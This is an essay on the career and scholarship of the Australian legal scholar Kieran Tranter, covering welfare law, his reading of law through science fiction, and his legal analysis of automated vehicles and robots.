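# Kieran Tranter: career and work in law, technology and the future

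## Who is Kieran Tranter, and how did his career run?

Kieran Tranter is an Australian legal scholar who holds the Chair of Law, Technology and Future in the School of Law at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), in Brisbane. He writes about how people make laws for technology, how they live with it and how it changes them, often drawing on science fiction and popular culture. He also works on more conventional legal questions, such as how Australian road law handles self-driving vehicles. According to his QUT profile, *Professor Kieran Tranter*, he wants his research "to shape humanity's technological future to be better than its technological past".

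His chair is in law and technology, a field that studies how law responds to and shapes technology, and how technology changes law. Scholars in the field often predict the likely form of a new technology, then search existing law for places where it will not fit. Tranter calls this a common approach in *The Challenges of Autonomous Motor Vehicles for Queensland Road and Criminal Laws* (2016), and follows it himself. But he has long wanted the field to use other methods as well. In *Nomology, Ontology, and Phenomenology of Law and Technology* (2007), he argued for detailed histories and for using science fiction to think about the guesses at the future in legal writing on technology. In his current invitation to doctoral students, published by QUT, he mentions 25 years of research on law and technology and asks for projects on old and everyday technologies as well as new ones.

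His second field, cultural legal studies, treats films, novels, games and other culture as sources of ideas about law. For example, someone who drafts a rule about robots already has a picture of a robot in mind, and that picture may come more from films than from engineering. Green, Travis and Tranter (2024), in *The legal imaginary and science fiction*, argue that law has no meaning outside its place in a culture. Tranter (2024), in *The magnitudes of law and science fiction*, describes a community of scholars who read science fiction for the law in it, partly because the stories reflect the legal culture around them and partly because they are useful for exploring legal questions.

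### Degrees and first posts

Tranter has first degrees in science and law and a doctorate, all from Griffith University in south-east Queensland. His author note to a 2008 article on welfare law, written with Lyndal Sleep and John Stannard, lists "LLB (Hons), BSc (Griff)". By 2016 his author note listed "BSc, LLB (H1), PhD", where H1 means first-class honours. QUT gives no year for the doctorate, but he probably finished it between 2008 and 2010, because the 2008 note does not list it and Griffith gave him an academic excellence award for doctoral studies in 2010. If so, he had been teaching law for about a decade by then.

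Before teaching, Tranter worked in museums and in poverty law (legal work for people with little money), according to *Introducing Kieran Tranter* (2007), a blog post welcoming him as a guest writer. From 1999 to 2002 he was Lecturer and Social Justice Coordinator at the College of Law of the University of Notre Dame Australia in Fremantle, Western Australia.

### Griffith and QUT

He moved to Griffith Law School in 2003 and stayed until he joined QUT. He was a senior lecturer on the Gold Coast campus by early 2007 and an associate professor by 2016. He still held that rank in 2018, when he published the book *Living in Technical Legality*, which he presented as a hopeful story about human futures (Tranter, 2018).

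Tranter spent much of his time at Griffith on administration. He was convenor of higher degrees by research, a role that covers the admission, supervision and progress of a school's doctoral and research master's students. An undated profile by My Community Legal, a community legal centre, lists him in this post while he was still a senior lecturer. He also served as acting director of a research centre and as deputy head of school for both research and teaching, two posts that few academics both hold. Deputy heads in these posts typically help the head of school plan and support staff research and courses. He also edited the school's law journal for some years.

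QUT appointed him in 2019, and he is now a full professor there. According to an earlier QUT profile, he coordinated a law school research stream on the "datafication and automation of human life" and co-led another, on technologies of justice, in the university's Centre for Justice. He now directs the Human Technology Law Centre. In 2023 his school gave him an award for his research contribution. He later received the Faculty of Business and Law's Dean's Award for Research and Innovation Excellence, which his QUT profile dates to 2025 in the text and 2024 in the list of awards.

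### Teaching, and how to teach lawyers ethics

Tranter has mainly taught administrative law (how government bodies must make decisions, and how people can challenge them), civil procedure (the steps by which a non-criminal case moves through the courts) and legal theory. The first two are compulsory for anyone who wants to practise law in Australia. He has also taught law and culture as an elective, which is closer to his work on science fiction.

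In his other elective, Law Reform, students drafted and sent submissions to Australian parliaments and law reform bodies, which regularly ask for the public's views when they consider changing a law. The course was meant to teach students how research comes to have an effect outside a university. Griffith recognised his leadership of the course in 2018. QUT describes the award as a citation in one place and a Dean's "highly commended" certificate in another.

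He received an earlier citation in 2011 for leading the team that redesigned Griffith's legal theory courses. According to the version of his profile that QUT had online in 2024, the redesign was meant to address "student engagement and satisfaction concerns", which suggests that students had been unhappy with the courses and that he took on the job of fixing them. In his current profile, the stated aim is to enhance engagement and satisfaction. At QUT he coordinates a thesis subject that prepares law students for research degrees.

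He has also written about legal education, chiefly about ethics. *Grounding Legal Ethics Learning in Social Scientific Studies of Lawyers at Work* (Robertson and Tranter, 2006) begins from the traditional Australian view that students should learn a body of rules specific to the lawyer's role. As the title indicates, Robertson and Tranter wanted teachers to build on research into what lawyers do at work. It is sensible to worry about rule-based teaching, because a student can know every rule of professional conduct and still not know which situations in an ordinary office will put pressure on them.

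Five years later the same two scholars edited *The Ethics Project in Legal Education* with Lillian Corbin and Francesca Bartlett (Robertson, Corbin and colleagues, 2011). They organised the book around two questions: what students should take away from the teaching of legal ethics, and how a law school can create the conditions for learning it. Its contributors come from several countries and include Julian Webb, who wrote a chapter on the place of values in the law curriculum. Tranter was also first-named author of the introduction to a companion volume. According to the publisher, Routledge, the contributors to that volume defend legal ethics as a field of its own and resist its absorption into general philosophy, management or the study of regulation.

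### Social security law

Tranter has practised poverty law and has been involved with the National Welfare Rights Network, the Welfare Rights Centre and Legal Aid Western Australia. In 2007 he was academic editor of the *Social Security Reporter*. His most substantial work in this area concerns the rule for deciding whether a benefit claimant is single.

The rule matters because Australia pays higher welfare benefits to single people than to people with partners, on the assumption that couples share their costs. It also counts a partner's income and assets when it works out a payment. In the first half of 2007, the top fortnightly rate of Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, was $424.30 for a single person and $382.80 for someone with a partner. Officials therefore need a way to decide when two unmarried people are a couple, and scholars call this test the cohabitation rule. Section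 4(3) of the *Social Security Act 1991* lists five matters for officials to consider: the couple's finances, their household, their social life, any sexual relationship, and their commitment to each other. None of the five is decisive, and officials have to look at the relationship as a whole.

Sleep, Tranter and Stannard (2006), in *Cohabitation rule in social security law*, had already argued that a test this wide puts claimants under harmful surveillance, because it obliges officials to look into every part of their relationships. The longer article, *The Cohabitation Rule* (Tranter, Sleep and Stannard, 2008), based its argument on the work of the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that people cannot guide their conduct by a rule whose content they cannot know. Fuller expected people to resist such rules, but claimants seemed not to. Cohabitation cases made up less than five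 per cent of social security appeals between 2002 and 2006, and each year prosecutors won at least 95 per cent of the cases they brought against people for hiding a partner.

One possible explanation is that Centrelink, the agency that paid the benefits, was applying a vague rule well. The three authors preferred a second explanation, which Fuller had also allowed for, that officials can use coercion to create the appearance of acceptance. To support it, they read 79 decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the body that then reviewed federal government decisions, and interviewed 16 Centrelink clients. Women were 64 of the 88 clients in the tribunal cases and 15 of the 16 interviewees. Many of them lived in arrangements that illness, violence or lack of money had forced on them. One woman, whom the authors call Rosie, bought a house big enough for her dying daughter, her grandchildren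 and her disabled husband, from whom she had separated. The purchase led to an investigation.

The tribunal decisions also record that investigators matched Centrelink's data with the tax office's, followed up tip-offs from the public, collected bank records, leases and school enrolment forms, and sometimes watched people's homes. Interviewees said officers had told them to sign an admission or lose their payments, and had talked about jail.

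The article makes a good case that the rule was vague. In 2005–06 Centrelink's own review officers overturned 47 per cent of the cohabitation decisions they reviewed, against 32 per cent of decisions generally, which is roughly what one would expect if different officials were reading the same facts differently. The coercion argument is harder to assess. The interviewees had all approached the welfare rights network for advice, so they are likely to have had worse experiences than most. It also isn't clear that claimants were as submissive as the argument requires. In 2004–05, by the article's own figures, Centrelink claimed 2,540 cohabitation debts and its review officers received 1,528 cohabitation appeals. The two numbers do not cover quite the same people (a client could appeal without owing a debt), but they suggest that many claimants did challenge decisions. The interviews are still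 disturbing as accounts of how some officers behaved, and the article called for immediate change in this area, through better training in interviewing and possibly a transfer of fraud investigations to the federal police.

The rule is still in force. Kabare (2025), in *Entangled*, calls it the "couple rule" and describes the same five factors in the same section of the Act. Kabare's employer, the Brotherhood of St. Laurence, used *Entangled* in December 2025 to argue that tying payments to relationship status leaves women financially dependent and at greater risk of domestic violence.

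Surveillance connects Tranter's interests in welfare and technology. In 2014 he published an article on the car as evidence in social security decisions, and in 2017 he and Sleep wrote another about the mobile app Australians use to deal with the welfare system. His next major piece on social security was instead about a policy and the thinking behind it.

ParentsNext was a programme for parents of young children who received Parenting Payment, the successor to the single mother's pension. After a trial in ten local government areas, the government extended it nationally in July 2018. Officials selected parents, who then had to attend appointments and agree to a plan of activities or risk losing their payment. Private agencies, some of them for-profit, chose the activities and checked whether parents did them. Women made up 96 per cent of participants, and at the end of 2019 a fifth of participants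 identified as First Nations people.

Lydia Hamer, a graduate of the QUT law school, and Tranter argue in *Parents…Next* (2021) that the ParentsNext programme harmed the mothers it was supposed to help. They present it as the latest in a series of reforms that began in 1988, when the government first made unemployment benefits conditional on training, and continued with the privatisation of the public employment service ten years later. They call these reforms neoliberal, meaning that the reforms favoured markets and private providers and treated poverty as the fault of the poor. In their view, ParentsNext punished women for missing appointments and did little about what kept them out of work.

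Hamer and Tranter's strongest criticism is that the government justified the national programme by the success of the trial without good evidence. Its evaluation did not compare participants' circumstances before and after, did not establish that the programme had caused any improvement, and came out only after the expansion. Hamer and Tranter go on to conclude that the programme's real purpose was ideological. A weak evaluation alone doesn't support that larger claim, since governments also expand programmes out of haste or optimism. The two relied on policy documents, evidence to a Senate inquiry and press reports, and did not interview participants, whereas Tranter and his colleagues had done so for the cohabitation rule.

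He has since taken up a related problem, how not having a driver licence can lead to prison. Unlicensed driving is a common route into the criminal justice system for First Nations people, according to the abstract of a 2023 article he wrote with several colleagues, found in the publication record kept by ARDC, a national research data service. He and his colleagues call for licensing support that First Nations communities run themselves.

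## How did he come to study law through science fiction?

Tranter came to science fiction through space law, the treaties and legal writing that appeared once states began to put satellites and people into orbit. In *Terror in the Texts*, Tranter (2002) compared this law with the "golden age" of American science fiction, including 1950s work by Isaac Asimov and by Frederik Pohl and C. M. Kornbluth. He found the same hope and fear in both: the hope that technology would bring a future of plenty, which he called cornucopia, and the fear of a ruined future. He argued that neither the novelists nor the lawyers could separate the two. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 illustrates this. States call the exploration of space "the province of all mankind" in Article I and promise to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit in Article IV.

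Tranter later put the point more strongly, writing that space law in the 1960s and 1970s responded to the imaginings and anxieties of those stories. That is hard to establish, because the diplomats of 1967 had lived through the Cuban missile crisis and would have feared nuclear weapons without the stories. It is safer to say that novelists and lawyers drew on the same ideas about the future, regardless of who had them first.

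The 2002 article ends by proposing the cyborg, a being that is part organism and part machine, as a better picture. The American scholar Donna Haraway had made the cyborg famous in a 1985 essay, and both the idea and her work continued to influence Tranter.

### Battlestar Galactica and Frankenstein

By 2006 he had moved on to television. In *Battlestar Galactica as Popular Jurisprudence*, Tranter (2006) discussed the remade series at a law and society conference in Baltimore. The series follows the last human survivors of a war with the Cylons, machines that humans built and that can now pass for human. William MacNeil, a legal scholar who looks for legal theory in popular books and films, worked with Tranter on the Baltimore panel and on another in Helsinki. Simmons (2019), reviewing the book *Living in Technical Legality* under the same title, writes that Tranter's doctoral thesis grew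 out of those panels and that MacNeil supervised it. Tranter finished the thesis, *Technical Legality: Law, Technology, and Science Fiction*, at Griffith in 2010. He uses "technical legality" to mean a condition in which law and technology are intertwined and law itself works as a technology.

Tranter had already published the core of that idea in 2007. He started from how lawyers write about new technologies, using as his example an article on nanotechnology by the American law professor Glenn Reynolds. Reynolds observed that society had not yet considered the wider effects of the research, listed possible benefits and harms, and then spent most of the article comparing legal responses. He rejected both banning the technology and limiting it to military use, and recommended guidelines and licensing.

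To Tranter, this was the plot of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which a scientist is too absorbed in his work to think about its consequences, his creature is capable of good and evil, and the public cannot defend itself. The novel contains no institution that could have stopped Victor Frankenstein, and lawyers offer law as the missing one. But they treat law as a set of tools and choose among them by asking which will work best, which is also how people treat technology. The lawyer who calls on law to control the monster is therefore in Frankenstein's position, with a powerful creation of his own that can do good or harm.

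Tranter then used Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who served the Nazi government, and the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben to argue in the article that law as a pure instrument rests on a ruler's power over human bodies, with the concentration camp as its extreme form. He took from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger the idea that modern technology is a way of seeing everything, including people, as stock waiting for use. Tranter expected readers to object that law is a beast people tamed long ago. He replied that the car is familiar too, and was still the eleventh biggest killer in the world in 2002.

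Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian scholar of law and technological change, raised a different objection. Tranter had made the same argument in a 2007 blog post, *Frankenstein and Law as Technology*, and she commented on the post that she was still missing the "so what". She said that a critic of a proposed privacy rule has to show what harm the rule would do, not just say that law is a technology and technologies can be dangerous.

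She was right about this. The reply about cars shows only that familiar things can be dangerous, which she had already granted. Her own work starts from practical problems. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) argued that technological change often creates legal problems, although not every technology produces lawsuits and scholarship. This is compatible with the Frankenstein argument, because a lawyer who follows an old plot can still find a real gap in the law.

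### The two articles of 2011

In *The Law and Technology Enterprise* (2011), Tranter described the plot more exactly, arguing that legal writing on technology follows a template. It begins with a crisis event, his term for the moment when public alarm or excitement about a technology prompts calls for new law. The writer then projects the futures the technology might bring and calls for law to secure the good ones and prevent the bad ones.

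The template is useful because a reader can test it on almost any article about a new technology, but it doesn't show that the articles are wrong. Anyone who makes a rule about something new has to guess how people will use it. A lawyer who refused to guess would be little help to a parliament, so the question is where the guesses come from.

In 2007, Tranter introduced the phrase "speculative jurisdiction" for the authority over the future that lawyers claim when they write about technology. They ask "what if" the technology develops in a certain way, then offer evidence that the speculation is reasonable. His 2011 article *The Speculative Jurisdiction* examined legal writing on early space technology, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and virtual worlds. In all three areas, Tranter found lawyers using science fiction to place their subject and to justify writing about it. He concluded that science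 fiction is the source of lawyers' images of technological futures, and that lawyers would deal better with the complexity of technological change if they read science fiction more seriously.

The three cases make it plausible that lawyers use science fiction, but they are favourable cases, because novelists had written about space travel, laboratory-made babies and computer-generated worlds long before lawyers did. A harder test would be a technology that few novelists cared about, such as the photocopier. Photocopiers caused a serious problem for copyright law, and in 1975 the High Court of Australia had to decide whether a university was responsible for copying on its library machines. That dispute has no obvious source in science fiction. Tranter may have found a feature only of legal writing about spectacular technologies, which would still be worth knowing because parliaments hear most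 about those technologies.

### Dolly the sheep and the 2018 book

*Living in Technical Legality* (2018) grew out of the thesis and was Tranter's first book as sole author. Its first chapter, *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology*, begins with Lawrence Lessig's *Code* (1999), an influential book on regulating the internet, and with Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. When news of Dolly broke in 1997, journalists, health departments, law reform commissions and law schools almost immediately began to treat the sheep as a sign of a future that someone had to stop. In the early 2000s the worry spread to cloning human embryos for research and using embryonic stem cells. Tranter argues that lawmakers shifted their attention from what existed to what could exist.

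According to the abstract of the chapter *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology*, the resulting laws responded to visions of cloning that came directly from science fiction. All three parts of the Frankenstein story were present: monstrous technology, vulnerable humanity and saving law. People made the saving law by following a procedure in the present to control the future. Tranter regards these features as the marks of a technology, and this is how the book moves from "law and technology" to "law as technology".

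The next two chapters test the idea on fiction. Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels follow a line of galactic emperors and the desert planet on which their power depends. In *Dune, Modern Law, and the Alchemy of Death and Time*, Tranter uses them to think about sovereignty and about positivism, the view that a rule is law because someone with authority made it. He finds that sovereignty rests on death and time, or roughly the power to kill and the power to bind the future. Other critics had read Herbert as warning that control is an illusion and that people should withdraw from public life. Tranter thinks this reading neglects how public Herbert's heroes are.

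*Battlestar Galactica* ends by revealing that today's humans descend from both humans and Cylons, so "human" is no longer a safe category and viewers are part machine. In *Battlestar Galactica, Technology, and Life*, Tranter notes that this looks like the total victory of technology that Heidegger feared, but he reads the ending differently because the characters go on living and making choices. According to the abstract, he draws on Haraway and the philosopher Rosi Braidotti. He also introduces the phrase "responsibility for becoming", meaning responsibility for what the world turns into.

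Tranter explained this turn more plainly when the book came out. He was thinking of people who read about automation, surveillance and decisions by algorithm and conclude that human life as they know it is finished. He wanted to ask, "What if this is not the end?" He argued that people have lived with technology at least since they had tools and language, and that any human untouched by it, if one ever existed, disappeared long ago, yet people have gone on finding life worthwhile.

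In the second half of the book, Tranter asks how to live in this condition, using one story for each of three legal figures. He uses Octavia Butler's *Xenogenesis* trilogy, from the late 1980s, to discuss the legal subject, the person who has rights and duties. In the novels, aliens rescue the survivors of a nuclear war and restore the Earth, but they also want to merge humans with their own species. Butler's characters have very little freedom but must still decide how to treat each other. Tranter describes such a person as a node in networks, a place where bodies, information and rules meet, and calls the freedom they do have "structured agency". He thinks that a worker whose computer rejects a request nearly always has some choice left, even if it doesn't feel that way.

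*The Doctor and Technical Lawyering* (2018) uses Doctor Who to consider what makes a good lawyer. The Doctor has to decide when to use a machine that can go anywhere in time. *Mad Max and Mapping the Monsters in the Networks* (2018) sums up what Tranter values in the Doctor as memory, technical skill and "holding off", or restraint. Lawyers also have technical means of changing other people's lives. On this reading, a good lawyer remembers what earlier interventions did and sometimes chooses not to intervene.

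The third figure is the legal scholar, and the story is *Mad Max 2*, set in an Australian desert where people fight over petrol. Tranter reads the film together with Australia's real car culture. Simmons explains that Tranter objects to legal writing that treats the self-driving car simply as a threat to be controlled. Cars are also bound up with identity, myth and government, and a law that deals only with who pays after a crash may miss most of this. Tranter's scholar should map these connections and show people where they have room to act. This is the most practical part of the book because it gives researchers something to investigate.

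The book ends by arguing for a law of responsibility. Tranter's test for acting well is whether it nurtures life, and he also writes of empathy between people and of making the world richer in connections. He recognised that a story can lead people towards terrible things. *Xenogenesis and the Technical Legal Subject* describes how Schmitt looked for myths to strengthen the state and found them in Nazism.

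It is doubtful whether Tranter's principle of nurturing life gives enough guidance. In the book's main example, the argument over embryo research, opponents wanted to protect the life of embryos and supporters wanted to save patients, so both sides could accept the principle and still disagree. In *Deserts and Technical Legality*, the abstract of the last chapter, he also asks how anyone could pick out law among the flows of a network if nurturing life is the test, and he leaves the question open.

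### The reviews, and whether fiction is evidence

Simmons, a law professor at the University of South Dakota, reviewed the book warmly. He called it the first sustained attempt to assess science fiction from the standpoint of law and the humanities, and he admired Tranter's skill in finding legal lessons in stories with hardly any lawyers. But he thought Tranter's hopeful vision was "never fully explained". That criticism seems fair, because Tranter is much clearer about the loss of the separate human being of older legal theory than about what a court or parliament should do now.

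For the 2020 paperback of *Living in Technical Legality*, the publisher quotes Everett Hamner's review in *Science Fiction Studies*. Hamner liked that Tranter looks past courtrooms to the function of law in society. The publisher also quotes Arthur Cockfield, who called the book "masterful". Cockfield was hardly neutral, because Tranter had built on his 2005 suggestion that law is technology.

de Zwart (2022), in *Kieran Tranter, Living in Technical Legality*, opened her review with a SpaceX launch in November 2020. The crew had taken along a soft toy of the character known as Baby Yoda, which floated free when the capsule reached weightlessness. For de Zwart the moment showed how strongly science fiction connects people emotionally with technology. It does show that, though affection for a character is some way from influence on a statute.

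A claim that science fiction shaped a particular law needs ordinary historical evidence, such as speeches, committee reports and judgments. Some of this evidence exists. The legal scholar Mitchell Travis pointed out in *Making Space* that judges had commented on science fiction in a number of decisions. But a politician who mentions *Frankenstein* in a debate on cloning may have decided how to vote long before and be using an example that everyone knows. To show influence, one would want cases where the story came before the position.

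No parliamentary record could settle the claim that *Dune* exposes what modern law rests on. Tranter says he treats the novels as a contribution to legal theory, not an analogy for it. This is reasonable up to a point, because a novel can work like a philosopher's thought experiment and make a reader notice something, which the reader must then check against real law. But the choice of story matters a great deal. Someone who began with *Star Trek*, where planets join a federation and officers argue about its rules, might conclude that law rests on agreement more than on the power to kill. Tranter's readings are a good source of ideas about law, but they can't show that his ideas are better than the ones another story would have produced.

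### Later versions of the idea

Some of his later work relies less on fiction. In *The machine runs itself* (2021), Goding and Tranter returned to cloning and studied 23 years of Australian law on embryos. They drew on an ethics committee's report from 1998, a parliamentary inquiry from 2001, two Acts from 2002, expert reviews from 2005 and 2011, and an amending Act passed between those reviews. They concluded that this lawmaking was a highly automated process in which technical experts managed competing values. One legal academic, Loane Skene, sat on both expert reviews.

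This is a better argument for law as technology than the Frankenstein irony because it is specific about who did what, and it goes some way towards the detail that Bennett Moses had asked for. But although the experts may have set the terms of the debate, they didn't control the outcome. Members of parliament had conscience votes on these laws, which freed them from party instructions. In November 2006 the Senate approved the change that allowed some cloning of embryos for research by 34 votes to 32. If one senator had switched sides, the bill would have failed on a tied vote.

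Tranter also wrote about the excited language surrounding new technologies in *Disrupting technology disrupting law* (2021) and, with Lachlan Robb, in *Hype and cultural imaginary* (2024). An imaginary is a shared stock of stories and images through which people picture a technology and its future. This is a more careful idea than the storehouse of 2011, since people can share a picture without having taken it from a particular book. The mood had darkened by 2022, when Green, Travis and Tranter wrote in *Jurisprudence of the Future* of looming war, climate catastrophe and inequality, and looked to science fiction for other futures and new approaches to justice.

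Tranter's most recent account of the subject, a 2024 chapter on the "magnitudes" of law and science fiction, separates uses of science fiction that the earlier work tended to run together. The first group is scholars who deliberately read science fiction for its law. The second is lawyers who want law to "catch up" with technology and whose picture of that technology comes from fiction. Here he returns to his starting point, with the example of the first space lawyers, who took their ideas of what spacecraft might do from pulp space adventures. Finally, he looks for science fiction in legal theory itself, chiefly in *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In that book, Hart explains why every legal system restricts violence by asking readers to imagine people with shells like giant land crabs, who could draw their food from the air and had no way to hurt one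 another.

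## What has he argued about automated vehicles, robots and AI?

When he writes about road law, Tranter mostly leaves science fiction aside and works as other lawyers do, reading statutes and cases, looking for gaps and recommending changes. The fullest example is his 2016 article on Queensland, written while he was at Griffith. He chose one state so he could go into detail, but expected his findings to apply elsewhere because most Australian states have nearly identical road rules.

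In 2016 Tranter sorted vehicles by level of automation, using a US government scale from 0 to 4. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the vehicle can manage one control, as with cruise control, and at level 2 it manages two or more together while the driver watches the road. A level 3 vehicle drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver can look away but must be able to take over after some warning. A level 4 vehicle drives the whole journey and can travel empty. Tranter's later work uses the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale from 0 to 5. On that scale, a level 4 system may drive itself only in some conditions, while a level 5 system does so in all of them. Level 4 on the older scale is therefore closer to level 5 on the newer one.

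### Who gets the ticket?

Tranter asked what happens under Queensland law when a car drives itself. Three phrases in that law tie a human to a vehicle. The road rules apply to a driver, meaning a person "in control of" the vehicle. A drunk person commits an offence by being "in charge of" a vehicle, and a person who "operates" one dangerously commits a crime. In an ordinary car, all three phrases usually describe whoever is behind the wheel. Tranter began with a simple case in which police catch an automated vehicle breaking a road rule and someone has to get the ticket.

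Tranter argued that a level 4 vehicle legally has no driver. Courts decide who is driving by looking at who uses the steering, accelerator and brake. The occupant of a level 4 vehicle uses none of them and is only a passenger. The vehicle controls them, but it can't be the driver because a driver has to be a "person". Tranter assumed that manufacturers would program the road rules into their vehicles, so he didn't expect anarchy. He thought traffic lights and stop signs might become unnecessary once all vehicles could communicate with each other.

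He was more concerned about level 3, which he expected sooner. Suppose a driver in a traffic jam hands over to the car and starts reading. The car follows the traffic into an intersection, has to stop suddenly and blocks the crossing. Under the road rules, a driver must not enter a blocked intersection. But the human didn't decide to enter it and the car can't be a driver, so arguably nobody has broken the rule. The opposite problem could arise from the rule that drivers must have "proper control" of their vehicles. A court that read this strictly could find that people commit an offence just by switching on a level 2 or 3 system.

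The drink-driving law is much wider, because judges have treated anyone able to set a vehicle in motion as "in charge of" it. A drunk person who rides home alone in a level 4 car would probably commit an offence, although the same person could legally go home in a taxi. Queensland's exception for people who sleep off the alcohol in a parked car would not cover someone in a moving one. Tranter thought the public would need to debate whether to change the law. Two years later the National Transport Commission (2018), which advises Australian governments on transport law, recommended in *Changing driving laws to support automated vehicles* that drink and drug offences should not apply to passengers in vehicles that only ever drive themselves.

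Tranter thought that if a level 4 vehicle drove dangerously, which should happen only if something went wrong with it, its occupant was unlikely to be guilty of dangerous driving. A Queensland passenger was once convicted of this offence for throwing bottles at the vehicle behind, so a person can "operate" a vehicle without being in the driver's seat. But merely telling a car where to go is not comparable. Even if a court did treat the occupant as the operator, an honest and reasonable belief that the car was safe would be an excuse, though not one available to someone who knowingly set off in a faulty car.

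Prosecutors might instead charge the manufacturer, or the company that last updated the software, since a corporation can be a "person" in criminal law. They would have to trace the dangerous driving to the company's "directing mind and will", usually its board and chief executive. Tranter thought this arguable but didn't know whether anyone would try it. It looks difficult, because a board that approves a car has not usually approved the fault in it. The offence may also change, as the Queensland Government introduced the *Criminal Code (Dangerous Driving) and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2026* to the state parliament in June 2026.

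He was less worried about hackers. Existing offences already cover breaking into a car's computer, taking control of the car and abducting the person inside, although police would struggle to find the hacker and prove the case.

Tranter recommended filling the gaps in the road rules with a definition from California, under which the person who switches on the automated system counts as the driver. This would make clear whom the police could ticket and that using the system is lawful. He also thought it would keep a level 3 driver alert enough to step in before the car broke a rule. That is hard to accept, because a level 3 driver by definition doesn't have to watch the road. Nevada had already changed its law to let drivers use their phones while such a car drives itself. The definition is even harsher at level 4, because it makes a passenger responsible for software they can't inspect or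 correct.

The article leaves out privacy and civil liability, including who pays compensation after a crash. Tranter acknowledged this, and he called the balance of liability between owners and manufacturers the biggest issue for the future. The omission still limits the article, because most people hurt by an automated car will want compensation at least as much as a prosecution.

### Safety forecasts

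In April 2016, Tranter and Mark Brady, then a doctoral candidate at Griffith, told the road safety committee of the New South Wales parliament that they "strongly believe" driverless technology will make roads safer (Tranter and Brady, 2016, *Submission to the Staysafe (Road Safety) Committee of NSW*). Australia's road deaths had levelled off at about 1,300 a year despite better roads, safer cars and public campaigns. In New South Wales in 2011, driver factors such as distraction and alcohol played a part in 7,725 accidents, compared with only 886 for mechanical faults. Tranter and Brady called removing the driver the "obvious next step", though they accepted that faulty hardware and software would cause some accidents.

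The case is plausible, but those figures can't establish it. They count the accidents in which drivers failed and leave out the far more numerous occasions when drivers avoided an accident. The low number for mechanical faults comes from cars in which people made nearly all the decisions. The committee needed the accident rate of automated vehicles in comparable traffic, and in 2016 there was little evidence on that.

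The submission and the article also repeated promises by Nissan and General Motors to sell fully driverless cars by 2020, which neither company kept. Tranter had reason to be wary of such promises, because in 2011 he had criticised lawyers for relying on projected futures. He cites that criticism in the 2016 article, in a footnote to his own description of the method, but doesn't discuss it. The missed date does little harm to his legal analysis, because he tied each conclusion to a level of automation, not a year.

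### Stopping a car that has no driver

In *Applicability of State and Territory Roadside Enforcement Powers to Automated Vehicles*, written for the National Transport Commission, Brady, Tranter and Bennett (2021) searched the laws of all eight states and territories for powers to stop vehicles, investigate crashes and obtain data. Powers to investigate crashes seemed adequate. Powers to obtain and share a vehicle's data were patchier, and some depended on there being a driver. This could matter a great deal after a crash, when the police need to know whether the human or the system was in control.

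The stopping powers differ by type of vehicle. For ordinary cars, the law generally lets officers give the driver orders, often only if they suspect an offence. Brady and colleagues read this as respect for the car as private property. Officers have wider powers over trucks, buses and taxis, because the public has an interest in safe freight and passenger transport.

The three returned to the subject in a 2025 article in *Computer Law and Security Review*. They used the term "driver dilemma" for the difficulty of saying who, in law, is the driver of a vehicle that largely drives itself. *But officer, I wasn’t driving!*, a summary from Charles Darwin University, where Brady now works, gives examples. In South Australia, an authorised officer can direct a driver to stop, but a driver must be a "person", so the officer has nobody to direct if the system is driving. In New South Wales, officers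 can stop a taxi or hire vehicle regardless of who is driving it. The three recommended changing road traffic law to follow passenger transport law, so that the power to stop applies to the vehicle.

This is a neat solution because it would extend a kind of power that Australian officers already use. But if parliaments copied passenger transport law in full, police might be able to stop private cars on wider grounds than they can now. Parliaments could avoid this by keeping the present grounds for a stop and changing only the words that direct the order to a driver.

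However, a legal power to stop an automated car doesn't ensure that the car will pull over. Brady and Tranter (2024), in *Submission Automated Vehicle Safety Reforms*, pointed out that the car might wrongly detect a police signal and stop somewhere dangerous. They preferred to let officers communicate with the car directly. If each manufacturer had its own protocol, an officer would first have to work out from a distance which system the car was using, so Brady and Tranter asked for a small number of national standards.

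### The national law

That submission responded to the federal government's plan for an Automated Vehicle Safety Law. The plan would make a company responsible for each automated driving system throughout its life, and a national regulator would supervise the company. Brady and Tranter supported this arrangement. It is better than the one Tranter took from California in 2016 because it puts the main duty on the people who can fix the software.

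Brady and Tranter worried most that owners might end up with a car that no longer worked if its manufacturer left Australia, as General Motors had done, or stopped supporting its system after ten years. At the start of 2023, 43 per cent of vehicles registered in Australia were more than ten years old. The loss would fall mostly on people who buy old cars and have no other transport, many of them in remote and First Nations communities. Brady and Tranter suggested making companies support their systems for at least 20 years, creating a body of last resort to take over abandoned systems, and requiring every automated vehicle to have a manual mode. A mandatory manual mode would rule out shuttles without a steering wheel, which they and Bennett had discussed in 2021.

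They also objected to manufacturers using words like "autopilot" for level 2 systems, which need constant supervision. In 2024 Britain made it possible to punish such language as a crime, and they thought Australia might benefit from a similar offence. But they saw advantages in existing consumer law, which lets misled buyers seek compensation themselves.

Australia still has no national law in force for automated vehicles. Ministers had agreed to aim for a complete set of rules by 2020, according to the National Transport Commission. Mondaq's *Wheels in motion* reported that when the government opened its consultation in April 2024, it was preparing for automated vehicles to reach the market as soon as 2026. In mid-2026 the law firm Astris Law described the reform as unfinished and said each trial still needed its own permission.

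In 2016, Tranter found no immediate obstacle in Queensland's road or criminal law to a level 4 vehicle, since no general rule required a vehicle to have a driver. He called that situation untenable. His article didn't cover the separate national standards that vehicles have to meet. The Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles* gives a stricter account, explaining that current laws do not allow automated vehicles on public roads, because those laws assume a human driver.

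### Robots in fiction and in law

Tranter returned to science fiction with Vincent Goding, his co-author on the cloning study. In *The Robot and Human Futures*, Goding and Tranter (2023) argue that lawyers picture robots through a "human paradigm" inherited from popular stories. In this paradigm, the story is about what will happen to humans, the robot has a single body, and robots and humans are separate kinds of being. They find all three features in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot" and in which robots wipe out humanity. They also find them in Isaac Asimov's stories, where built-in laws make robots serve people safely. Even films about a machine intelligence spread across a network tend to end with the heroes destroying its physical core.

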